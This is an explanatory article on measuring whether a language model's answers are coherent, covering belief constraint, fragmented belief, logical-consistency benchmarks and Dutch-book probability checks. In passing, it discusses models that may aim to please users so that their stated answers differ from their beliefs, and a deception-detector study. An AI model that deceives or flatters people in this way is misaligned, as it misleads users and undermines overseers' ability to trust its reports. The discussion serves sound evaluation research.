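# Testing whether a language model's beliefs are coherent by predicting its answers from its other answers

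## What does it mean for one answer to predict another?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to respond to text with text. Users and researchers often describe these programs as believing things, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that a certain patient probably has kidney disease. One way to check such a description is to ask the model many questions that depend on the same supposed belief and see whether some of its answers can be used to predict the rest. The tools for this come from logic, probability theory, machine learning and psychometrics (the measurement of abilities and attitudes by tests), and interpreting the results is partly a philosophical question.

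The check assumes that a belief affects many answers. A traveller who believes that the last train leaves at ten will say so if a stranger asks. She will also turn down a second dessert at half past nine, and expect a friend still at the table at a quarter past ten to need a taxi. If she said "ten o'clock" but did neither of the other things, we would start to wonder whether she had only learned to repeat the words.

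The clearest early statement of the idea comes from political science. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by "constraint". He defined constraint as the success an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes would have in predicting the others. For example, an observer who knows that an American opposes the expansion of Social Security, the public pension scheme, will guess that the person also opposes federal aid to education and a steeply progressive income tax. For beliefs that change, Converse defined constraint as the probability that a change in one idea would require, from the holder's point of view, some compensating change in others.

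Converse then measured it by comparing 1958 candidates for Congress with a cross-section of that year's electorate, using a coefficient of association where 0 means no association.

| Average association between answers | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Among domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Among foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | .25 | .11 |
| Between issues and party preference | .39 | .11 |

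A candidate's views on domestic policy predicted his views on foreign policy slightly better than one domestic view predicted another among the public.

Converse thought logic did little to connect people's beliefs. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget all at once, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. He thought social transmission mattered much more. People learn packages of ideas without learning why the ideas go together. He supposed that most Americans knew Communists were atheists in the same way they knew oranges are orange. A language model learns from text full of such packages, so its answers could constrain one another for the same reason.

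### Putting a number on it

Predictability across questions is how much better an observer can guess a model's answer to one question after seeing its answers to others. Suppose someone shows a model the records of 100 patients and asks two questions about each: A, whether the patient probably has kidney disease, and B, whether a doctor should order a test for it. The model answers yes to A for 60 patients. It answers yes to B for 90% of those 60 and for 15% of the other 40.

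| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 54 | 6 |
| A: no | 6 | 34 |

An observer who knows only the totals does best by always guessing yes to B, and is right 60% of the time. An observer who also sees the answer to A guesses the same answer for B, and is right for 54 + 34 patients, or 88%.

Information theory gives a second measure. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. For B, this is 0.971 bits before we know the answer to A. It falls to 0.469 if that answer is yes and to 0.610 if it is no, an average of 0.525 over the 100 patients. So the answer to A gives about 0.45 bits of information about B.

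The second measure can detect relationships that the first misses. If the model said yes to B for 95% of the patients in the first group and 60% in the second, the observer would guess yes either way and gain no accuracy from seeing the answer to A. That answer would still provide about 0.14 bits of information, because it changes how confident the observer should be in the guess.

### Where the variation comes from

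If the model had answered yes to B for every patient, the observer would have been right every time without seeing the answer to A, so A would have added nothing. One answer can help predict another only when the answers vary. They can vary for four reasons, and what a study is about depends on which one it chooses.

An investigator can ask different models the same questions. Converse used this design with people, and item response theory is usually applied to such data, predicting each answer from the respondent's ability and the properties of the question. The design shows whether respondents differ from one another in a systematic way, but it shows less about any one respondent. For example, political candidates' answers on housing and schools may correlate because their parties set both positions, so a candidate who changed his mind about housing might not reconsider schools.

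The patients above illustrate variation across cases. The investigator asks one model about many situations and tests whether some part of its assessment of each situation is reflected in all its answers about that situation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) mainly uses this approach. It puts sixteen prompts to a model about each of 500 cases and uses the answers to infer a latent variable, meaning one that is not directly observed, which it interprets as the model's degree of belief.

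A model's answers can also vary with context, when the question and the case stay fixed but the text before them changes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after text has accumulated in its context, whether another agent was trying to persuade the model or the model was only reading. If the model's statements and actions change together, each predicts the other across contexts. This is close to Converse's second kind of constraint, which concerns change.

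Finally, models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on two tries. If an investigator asks question A in one fresh conversation and question B in another, the random draws are independent. For a fixed model and fixed prompts, the answer to A then cannot help predict the answer to B, however firm the model's underlying opinion. Only shared text can link the answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore also sample several stretches of reasoning about one case and ask questions at the end of each. This tests whether a model instance, meaning the model together with the particular text it is working from (its context window), arrives at a view and keeps to it.

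### Predictable, coherent, true

A set of answers is coherent if it doesn't break the rules of logic or probability. Answers can be predictable without being coherent. For example, the answers of a model that says yes to every question are perfectly predictable, but they contradict each other, because the model says yes both when asked whether the Nile is longer than the Danube and when asked whether the Nile is not longer than the Danube.

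Strictly defined, predictability across questions is zero for this model, since the observer needs no earlier answers to guess the next one. But suppose half the models in a group are like this one and the other half say no to everything. The observer now has a 50% chance of guessing the first answer and, after seeing it, a 100% chance of guessing the second. That is as much predictability as two yes-or-no answers can have, even though every model in the group contradicts itself. The score would be the same for a group in which half the models accepted only the first statement and half accepted only the second. The link between the answers runs in the opposite direction in that group, but a measure of the link's strength doesn't record its direction. For much the same reason, Converse treated strength and direction separately. He measured constraint by the absolute size of his coefficients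 and used their signs to check whether the public joined the same opinions together as the politicians did, which it often didn't.

A coherent model's answer to a statement settles its answer to the statement's denial. So if a model's answers vary and its answer to the statement does not predict its answer to the denial, the model has broken a rule of logic somewhere. Low predictability between a statement and its denial is therefore evidence against coherence, but high predictability is not evidence for it. When two questions are logically unrelated, low predictability is not evidence against coherence either, because any combination of opinions about, for example, the Nile and the capital of France is coherent.

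A model's answers can be predictable and coherent but still false. For example, a model could say that Lyon is the capital of France, tell travellers to go there to see the parliament, and deny that Paris is the capital.

### Beliefs in fragments

Converse sometimes thought that people held real beliefs even when their answers didn't fit together. Other researchers had found that Americans endorsed general principles of freedom and tolerance, but that this support faded when questions turned to specific cases. Converse took both opinions to be "honestly held". He thought people kept them as two independent beliefs because they lacked the grasp of context to see that the case fell under the principle.

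Philosophers call this condition fragmented belief. Different bodies of belief guide a person's answers in different contexts, and nothing reconciles them. The standard example comes from David Lewis, who recalled in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. Each of these was true according to his beliefs, but he argued that their conjunction was not, because different fragments were active in different situations and the whole system was never active at once. One fragment included the street's direction, another included the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Once Lewis put the fragments together, he came to think that both ran northeast–southwest.

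Lewis held that within a fragment ordinary logic applies without restriction. An inference from a single premise is therefore safe, since it cannot mix fragments, but an inference from two premises may draw them from fragments that disagree. On this view, a respondent could pass every check on single statements and still fail checks that combine them. Testing may also make the answers more consistent. Converse describes an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire and never told the students that the parts were connected. A week later the students answered again, and their answers were measurably more consistent. With a language model, an investigator can choose whether to allow this effect by asking the questions in one conversation or in separate ones.

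The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used fragments to explain how people can fail to believe the logical consequences of what they believe. Elga and Rayo (2019) build on this idea in *Fragmentation and information access*. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot say. We would wrongly predict that he can answer both questions if we simply said he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, and that he can answer neither if we said he doesn't. Elga and Rayo instead use an "access table", which lists the information available to Jack under each condition of questioning. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) argues more generally that such models handle information available for some purposes but not others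 better than a unified model does, though he concedes that how to construct them is still an open problem.

One obvious worry is that a table with enough rows will fit anything. Elga and Rayo therefore require conditions fine enough to capture the person's dispositions but coarse enough to leave a systematic description. Norby raises a more basic objection in *Against fragmentation*. Predicting what a fragmented believer will do requires knowing which fragment is active, and Norby thinks the only account of "active" is that the fragment is guiding behaviour. The theory then reduces to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it. It also fails to distinguish belief from going along with something for the sake of a conversation, which likewise guides behaviour in some circumstances and not in others.

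Norby's second point is a more serious problem for language models than for people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. From the outside, a role would look much like a fragment. The first point seems at least partly answerable if an investigator names the conditions in advance and then predicts answers under them that nobody has yet collected. Such tests are necessary to tell fragments from noise.

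### Is being predicted all there is to believing?

Interpretationism, a philosophical view that goes back to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires when they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Smolin and Wilder cite a recent formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, believing consists in being predictable in this way, not in some further fact that successful predictions point to.

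Under interpretationism, predictability across questions isn't enough. The prediction must come from attributing a belief and a desire to the model together. A model that says yes to everything is completely predictable, but the rule that predicts it mentions no beliefs, and the hypothesis that it is a rational believer predicts its answers badly. Attributing both is difficult because different combinations of belief and desire can predict the same answer. If a model declines a bet, it may doubt the outcome or dislike risk, and we can't tell which from one answer.

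Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think belief requires an internal state that represents the thing believed and plays the right part in producing behaviour. For them, good prediction is only evidence that such a state exists. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes the representational view as one on which an explicit representation is both necessary and sufficient for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that representationalists may need a stricter condition, since a representation that did not stably guide behaviour from prompt to prompt might not count. If so, behaviour matters to representationalists as well as to those who define belief by it.

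A sceptic can go further and deny that prediction is even evidence of belief. Human writers mostly talk as people with beliefs do, so a program that imitated them well would give answers that predict one another whether or not it believed anything. If the pattern is equally likely either way, observing it shouldn't change anyone's view of whether the program has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still decline to use the word "belief". They claim only that describing a model as having beliefs is useful for predicting what it will do next, and the objection doesn't affect that claim.

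The worry that Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is instability, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute the answers to a single believer. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, so an investigator should look for answers that predict one another within a conversation, but not necessarily across conversations. The second is that the model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and its words may differ from its beliefs. The first reply can be tested, but the second is harder to use because it can excuse any failure of prediction unless someone has independent grounds for saying when the model is lying.

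### Do the rules of coherence apply to a language model?

If a model contradicts itself, that is a fault only if the model ought to be consistent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the irrational, which falls short of the norms of reason, from the arational, to which those norms do not apply. For example, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational.

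They begin with an argument that a language model, like a toaster, has no beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that you are a chef. A model that has only had its initial training on text has a different standard. Its internal states do their job if they help it predict how the text continues. An accurate internal picture of the world would be only a means to that end, and an inaccurate one that predicted the text better would be no worse for being false. The text is also full of contradictions. People ought to be consistent because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions, but it is unclear why a program trained to match inconsistent writing should be consistent.

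Hofweber and colleagues answer that most models in use have had further training, in which human raters reward truthful replies, among other things. Such training can give a model's internal states a new function. If truth becomes a standard for those states, so does coherence, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not quite the same as rewarding what is true, and leave open how close the connection to truth must be.

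Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Because a model assigns probabilities to words, not to propositions, they propose asking it whether something is the case, adding up the probability of every way of assenting, and dividing by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. A model that gives 0.5 to "yes", 0.1 to "no" and the rest to evasions has a credence of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The definition does not require the credences in a statement and its denial to sum to one. The method measures only what the model reveals, and they say that it would fail for a model able to lie.

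The philosopher James Joyce argued on grounds of accuracy that credences in a statement and its denial should sum to one. We can score a set of credences by adding up the squared distance of each from the truth, counting 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. A model with credence 0.7 in a statement and 0.6 in its denial scores 0.45 if the statement is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whichever statements are true. Any system that aims at accuracy, whether a person or a language model, therefore has a reason to be coherent.

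An observed contradiction is still hard to interpret, because a model that has been through both kinds of training is subject to two standards at once. It may have failed to be coherent, or it may have succeeded in learning from incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest controlling the training text. In a companion study, Peter Hase and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on partly artificial data whose coherence they could set, and the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the data. Hofweber and colleagues take this result as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms apply to models to some extent. That inference looks weak, because a model subject to no such norm should produce the same result if it had merely learned its text well.

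## Do a model's answers respect negation and implication?

For some sets of questions, logic rules out certain combinations of answers, whatever the questions are about. An investigator can therefore find contradictions in a model's answers without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. It is harder to tell whether a contradiction comes from the model's beliefs or only from how it interpreted the questions.

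### Five checks and a score

A model is negation-consistent if it accepts exactly one of a statement and its denial. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, whether an albatross is an organism and whether it is not an organism. The model answered "true" both times.

A model's answers are implication-consistent if it never accepts one statement while rejecting another that follows from it. A model that accepts that an albatross is a bird should also accept that it is an animal. By contraposition, a model that rejects "an albatross is an animal" should also reject "an albatross is a bird".

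Contraposition and negation consistency are easy to mix up. As an example of failed contraposition, Calanzone and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" but accepted "an albatross is not an organism". Accepting the second statement breaks negation consistency, because the model had also accepted that an albatross is an organism. The pair doesn't break contraposition, which applies only if the model accepts the first statement.

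Transitivity means that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives the example that a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal. Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer to differently worded versions of a question, such as "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?"

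*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) scores a model on rules like these by dividing the number of rules it breaks by the number that apply. A rule applies if the model accepts its "if" part. Suppose a model accepts that a penguin is a bird, an animal and a fish, but rejects that it has gills and that it is a mammal.

| Rule | Applies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If it is a bird, it is an animal | Yes | Kept |
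| If it is a bird, it is not a fish | Yes | Broken |
| If it is a fish, it is not a bird | Yes | Broken |
| If it is a fish, it has gills | Yes | Broken |
| If it is a mammal, it has hair | No | Not counted |

The violation rate is three out of four, or 75%, but all three violations come from one answer. If the model had said that a penguin is not a fish, only the first two rules would apply, and it would satisfy both, so the rate would be zero. The rate therefore depends partly on how many rules the investigator wrote involving a wrong answer, and we shouldn't read it as the share of a model's beliefs that are incoherent.

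A model's answering habits also affect how consistent it appears. A model that says "yes" to everything satisfies every rule of the form "if it is a bird, it is an animal" and violates only rules that require a "no".

### BeliefBank and its successors

Kassner and colleagues wanted to repair contradictions as well as count them. They asked Macaw, a small question-answering model, about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. A program called a constraint solver then checked the answers against 2,612 weighted rules. It looked for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty for broken rules and overruled answers. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have clashed with Macaw's answer that a pine is a tree, so the solver dropped "vertebrate".

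The system also added Macaw's relevant earlier answers to the questions it was given. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the question included the model's earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

With the solver and the reminders together, accuracy rose from 69 to 87 on F1, a 100-point measure that penalises both accepting false statements and missing true ones. Making the answers more coherent also made them more accurate here because nearly all of Macaw's errors were false statements it had accepted, such as "A poodle is a bathroom." It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. When two answers clashed, the wrong one was therefore probably a "yes" that should have been a "no".

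Making a model's answers more coherent can make them less accurate. Macaw correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but the solver reversed that answer because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules together outweighed a strong one.

BeliefBank made a stored record coherent without changing the model. ConCoRD, from *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), did the same kind of repair without hand-written rules, using a second model to estimate which answers imply or contradict others. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes a system that builds a graph of the model's answers and the reasons for them, then removes contradictions. The system raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without harming accuracy.

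Calanzone and colleagues instead trained the model. For each rule, they add up the probabilities the model gives to all the combinations of answers that satisfy the rule, and use the negative logarithm of that sum as a penalty. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.5 to "a daffodil is mortal", and the rule is that the first implies the second. The rule is broken only if the first is true and the second is false, which has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, so the penalty is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. Raising "mortal" to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.09, but lowering "flower" to 0.1 cuts it to 0.05. With the rule alone, the penalty therefore falls further when the model gives up a true belief than when it learns a new one. One version of the penalty prevents this by fixing the first statement at its known truth value.

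In their experiments, models trained this way outperformed models that relied on an external solver. However, if developers train a model to satisfy certain rules, passing a test of those rules is weaker evidence about its beliefs.

### One question asked five ways

A more recent benchmark, from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), tests whether a model's answers stay consistent when questions are logically reformulated. It has 350 families of five questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. In one family, the base question states that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the rule with its contrapositive. The others ask whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, whether the ground is not wet (so the right answer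 changes to "no"), and whether the ground is "made wet". The last is a control that changes the grammar but not the logic.

A model passes a family only if it gets all five questions right. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. GPT-5.4 had the same score on the base questions and passed 86.6% of the families. The highest pass rate, 96.9%, came from o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning.

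GPT-5.4 also has a setting that makes it reason at length before answering. Gu and Chen gave the model no worked examples and ran it both with this setting off and with it set to high.

| Category (50 families each) | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Denying an "and" or an "or" (De Morgan's laws) | 100% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
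| "All" and "some" (quantifiers) | 92% | 20% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |

The 50% for nested negation may make the model look worse than it is. A single wrong answer fails a whole family, so the 25 failed families could contain as few as 25 wrong answers among 250.

Reasoning helped most on questions with several negations, but it made the quantifier results much worse. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong. To pass, a family's answers had to be correct as well as consistent, so a family that received this answer to all five questions would fail despite being consistent. At most five families can have failed this way, because the base question, double negation, flipped question and quantifier rewrite account for 114 of the 119 abstentions,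 leaving only five for the remaining question. GPT-5.4 therefore treated equivalent questions differently in at least 35 of the 40 failed families.

Simply telling the model to think step by step changed almost nothing. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% and GPT-5.4-mini rose from 60.3% to 61.7%.

Many of these questions supply their own premises, so they test whether a model can reason from those premises and provide little evidence of what it believed beforehand. A perfect score on multi-step inference therefore doesn't rule out fragmented belief. On Lewis's account, the difficulty arises when the premises are in different fragments, and putting them in one prompt removes it. The nested-negation family that Gu and Chen print is different because it asks about something the model already knows, that cats are mammals.

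### Does a model accept what its own answers imply?

An investigator can test standing beliefs by asking about the premises and the conclusion separately. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Leap-of-Thought, a dataset of triples of linked statements, such as "a bird has a wing", "a blackbird is a bird" and "a blackbird has a wing". The researchers found 593 of the 1,289 triples flawed and used the other 696.

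The coherence score is how often a model accepts the third statement in a triple when it accepts the first two. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so a model that thinks birds have fur should also think blackbirds do. GPT-4 scored 84.7%. The highest score was 88.6%, for Claude Instant 1.2, and the lowest was 72.6%, for Claude 2.0. All of these models are old, so their scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current systems.

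Ward and colleagues also report a contrapositive score, which is how often the model rejects the first statement among triples where it accepts the link but rejects the conclusion. GPT-4 scored 87.3%. This score adds less than it seems to, because a model fails either test by accepting the first statement and the link but rejecting the conclusion. Both scores therefore count the same violations and differ only in what they divide by.

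Across all the models' answers, coherence had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. Coherence alone doesn't show that a model's beliefs are connected, because a model that had memorised every fact separately would also be coherent. A model's errors are better evidence. In this dataset, the right answers about the bird and the blackbird always match. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 79.5% of all the questions correctly. If it had been equally accurate on each kind of question, and its errors had been unrelated, the two answers would have matched about 67% of the time (0.795² + 0.205²). They matched 87.9% of the time among the triples where it accepted the link.

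So one answer probably helped predict the other, even when both were wrong. The model may have based its answer about blackbirds on what it believed about birds. Or it may have tended to answer "yes", since a model that said yes to everything would accept every link and its answers would always match.

Leaning of this kind is common in newer models too. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" coming to a party "might" come, with extended reasoning turned off where possible. They scored questions whose right answer was "yes" separately from those whose right answer was "no", and called the lower score the model's "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5.

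Only nine models had a floor above 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7's was 0.57, and the highest was Gemma 4 31B's, at 0.675. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 54.8% of the questions right overall, but its floor was below 0.1 because it nearly always answered yes. Even when Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor using only questions without negation, just ten models exceeded 0.5, so negation wasn't the whole problem.

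### Contradiction or misreading?

A model that fails a question with stacked negations may have misread the question and still hold the belief being tested. Similarly, a voter who supports a new school might vote against it because the ballot question contained three negatives. We would say that she misread the question, not that she both wants and doesn't want the school.

GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negation when it reasoned before answering, which suggests that much of its trouble was of this kind. Reasoning gave the model no new information about cats, so it already had what it needed to answer correctly.

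Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes rather than surface changes cause the inconsistency, because models did well on the control that only changed the grammar. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 98.7% of those rewrites but only 72.4% of the contrapositives. The control shows that rewording alone isn't enough to cause the failures, but it can't distinguish misreading from incoherent belief, because a double negation or a contrapositive is harder to read as well as logically different.

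A better control keeps the logic fixed and changes only how the question expresses negation. Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid". The right answers were the same, but accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid".

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% with "incorrect" to 17.5% with "not correct". Guessing would score about 50%, so Sonnet was systematically giving the opposite answer. The likely reason is that "Is it not correct that he might come?" can be a request for agreement, like "He might come, mightn't he?", and someone who agrees will say yes. On that reading, Sonnet would have been right about 82% of the time, roughly as often as with "incorrect". An investigator who tested only the "not" wording could easily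 have mistaken an ambiguity in English for an incoherent belief.

Language models often give the same answer to a question and to its negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and inserted a negation. Eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, which for this question would mean naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

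Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. If the repetition came from a weak or divided belief about Spain, we would expect the reverse. Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the models and found that negation works partly by suppressing the original answer, and that the suppression is sometimes too weak when that answer is strongly supported. When they amplified the relevant internal changes in cases where Gemma 3 12B had repeated the original answer, the share of repeated answers fell from 100% to about 58%.

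They then trained the same model to make a stronger correction when it was more confident. On five benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, while accuracy on the original questions went from 37.2% to 37.4%. The training penalised changes to the original answers, which partly explains why accuracy was stable. Still, such a large change in how the model handled "not", with so little change in accuracy, is hard to explain if the earlier failures reflected what it believed about the facts.

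Calanzone and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B accepted both that an albatross is an animal and that it is a virus. Neither question contains a negation, so misreading negations can't explain every violation. A bias towards answering "yes" could explain this one, as could ignorance about viruses.

A different design could remove two of these explanations. An investigator can make a conflicting statement by replacing part of a true one with something false, so there is no "not" to misread. The investigator can also put the relevant facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to know them already. Each change has a drawback. "Lyon is the capital of France" and "Marseille is the capital of France" can't both be true, but they can both be false, so only accepting both is a contradiction. And when the facts are in the prompt, the model may be following the prompt, whatever it believed before.

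Rejecting both a statement and its apparent denial isn't always a mistake. If half the windows in a house are open, "the windows are open" and "the windows are not open" both seem wrong. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tests models on plural statements like these. Under one style of prompt, Llama 3.1 8B rejected both members of a pair 92% of the time, and a simple negation check would mark all of those pairs as contradictions.

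Probably the best way to separate misreading from incoherent belief is to vary the topic and the wording independently. If a model fails triple negatives about cats, capital cities and arithmetic alike, the problem is the triple negative. If it handles the same forms well on most topics but contradicts itself about whether viruses are alive, however plainly the question is put, the problem is more likely its view of viruses. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers also helps. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes, which read from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true, generalized to negated statements on most topics.

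A model with coherent beliefs may also contradict itself because it has no firm opinion. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its denial. Those credences are coherent, but if the investigator allows only "yes" or "no", a slight difference in wording could lead the model to answer "yes" to both. To find out, the investigator would have to ask for the probabilities and see whether they add up to one.

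## Do a model's stated probabilities fit together?

Asking for probabilities can separate an undecided model from one that contradicts itself. It also lets an investigator check many related statements at once.

The standard check is to imagine betting against the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial. That person should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 and pay $1 in total, so the person loses two cents either way. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, priced at someone's own stated probabilities, that loses them money whatever happens.

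The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists against someone's probabilities for a finite set of events if and only if those probabilities break the rules of probability. An investigator can therefore have a computer search for the best set of bets, instead of writing out the rules and counting violations as BeliefBank did. If no set of bets guarantees a profit, the probabilities are coherent.

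### The largest sure profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) base a measure on this theorem. They treat each probability a model states as the price of a ticket on that event. A bet of size b on an event with stated probability p gains b(1 − p) if the event happens and loses bp if it doesn't. A negative b means selling the ticket. The bettor may stake at most one unit in total. Their measure, arbitrage profit, is the most the bettor can be certain of winning.

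In one of their examples, a model forecast how a stock's price would move the next day, in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. It gave 0.4000 to a move between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a move between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a move between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys the two narrow ranges, which are too cheap together, and sells the wide one. With $100 at stake on each bet, the results are:

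| Bet | Move between −1 and 0 | Move between 0 and 1 | Any other move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "−1 to 0" for $40.00 | +$60.00 | −$40.00 | −$40.00 |
| Buy "0 to 1" for $38.33 | −$38.33 | +$61.67 | −$38.33 |
| Sell "−1 to 1" for $81.67 | −$18.33 | −$18.33 | +$81.67 |
| Total | +$3.34 | +$3.34 | +$3.34 |

The bettor wins $3.34 on total stakes of $300, or about 0.011 per dollar, whatever the stock does.

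The same number measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.011 and lowering that of the wide one by 0.011 makes them add up. No smaller adjustment would work, because closing a gap of 0.0334 by changing three numbers means moving at least one of them by at least a third of the gap.

For any finite set of events, the largest sure profit per unit staked equals the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. To see why the profit can't be larger, suppose some coherent set of probabilities is within 0.01 of the model's on every event. If those were the real probabilities, the bettor's expected profit couldn't exceed 0.01 per unit staked. A sure profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it can't be above 0.01 either. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to prove that the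 bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the gap.

The real probabilities of a set of events must fit together, so the equality also means that if a model's arbitrage profit is 0.05, at least one of its probabilities is wrong by at least 0.05. An investigator can know this before any of the events happens, but can't tell from the profit alone which probability is wrong.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) imagine a market in which the same violation loses a forecaster more money when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose one forecaster gives a statement and its denial probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals miss 1 by 0.1, and both forecasters would have an arbitrage profit of 0.05 on Andrews and Sarkar's measure. On Paleka and colleagues' measure, the first scores about 0.010 and the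 second about 0.057. The heavier penalty makes sense if we care about odds. The second forecaster's 0.01 puts the odds against the denial at 99 to 1, while the 0.11 needed to bring the total to 1 would put them at about 8 to 1.

### Fifteen models forecast the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (two stocks on each of 50 trading dates in late 2025). For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Those ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked the model for the probability of each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers.

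GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.002. Rounding can't explain even this small profit, because the models gave probabilities to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199. For comparison, a model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would have a profit of 0.25, because it would give four ranges a total probability of 2.

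Accuracy varied much less than coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. Still, the models' rankings on the two measures were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

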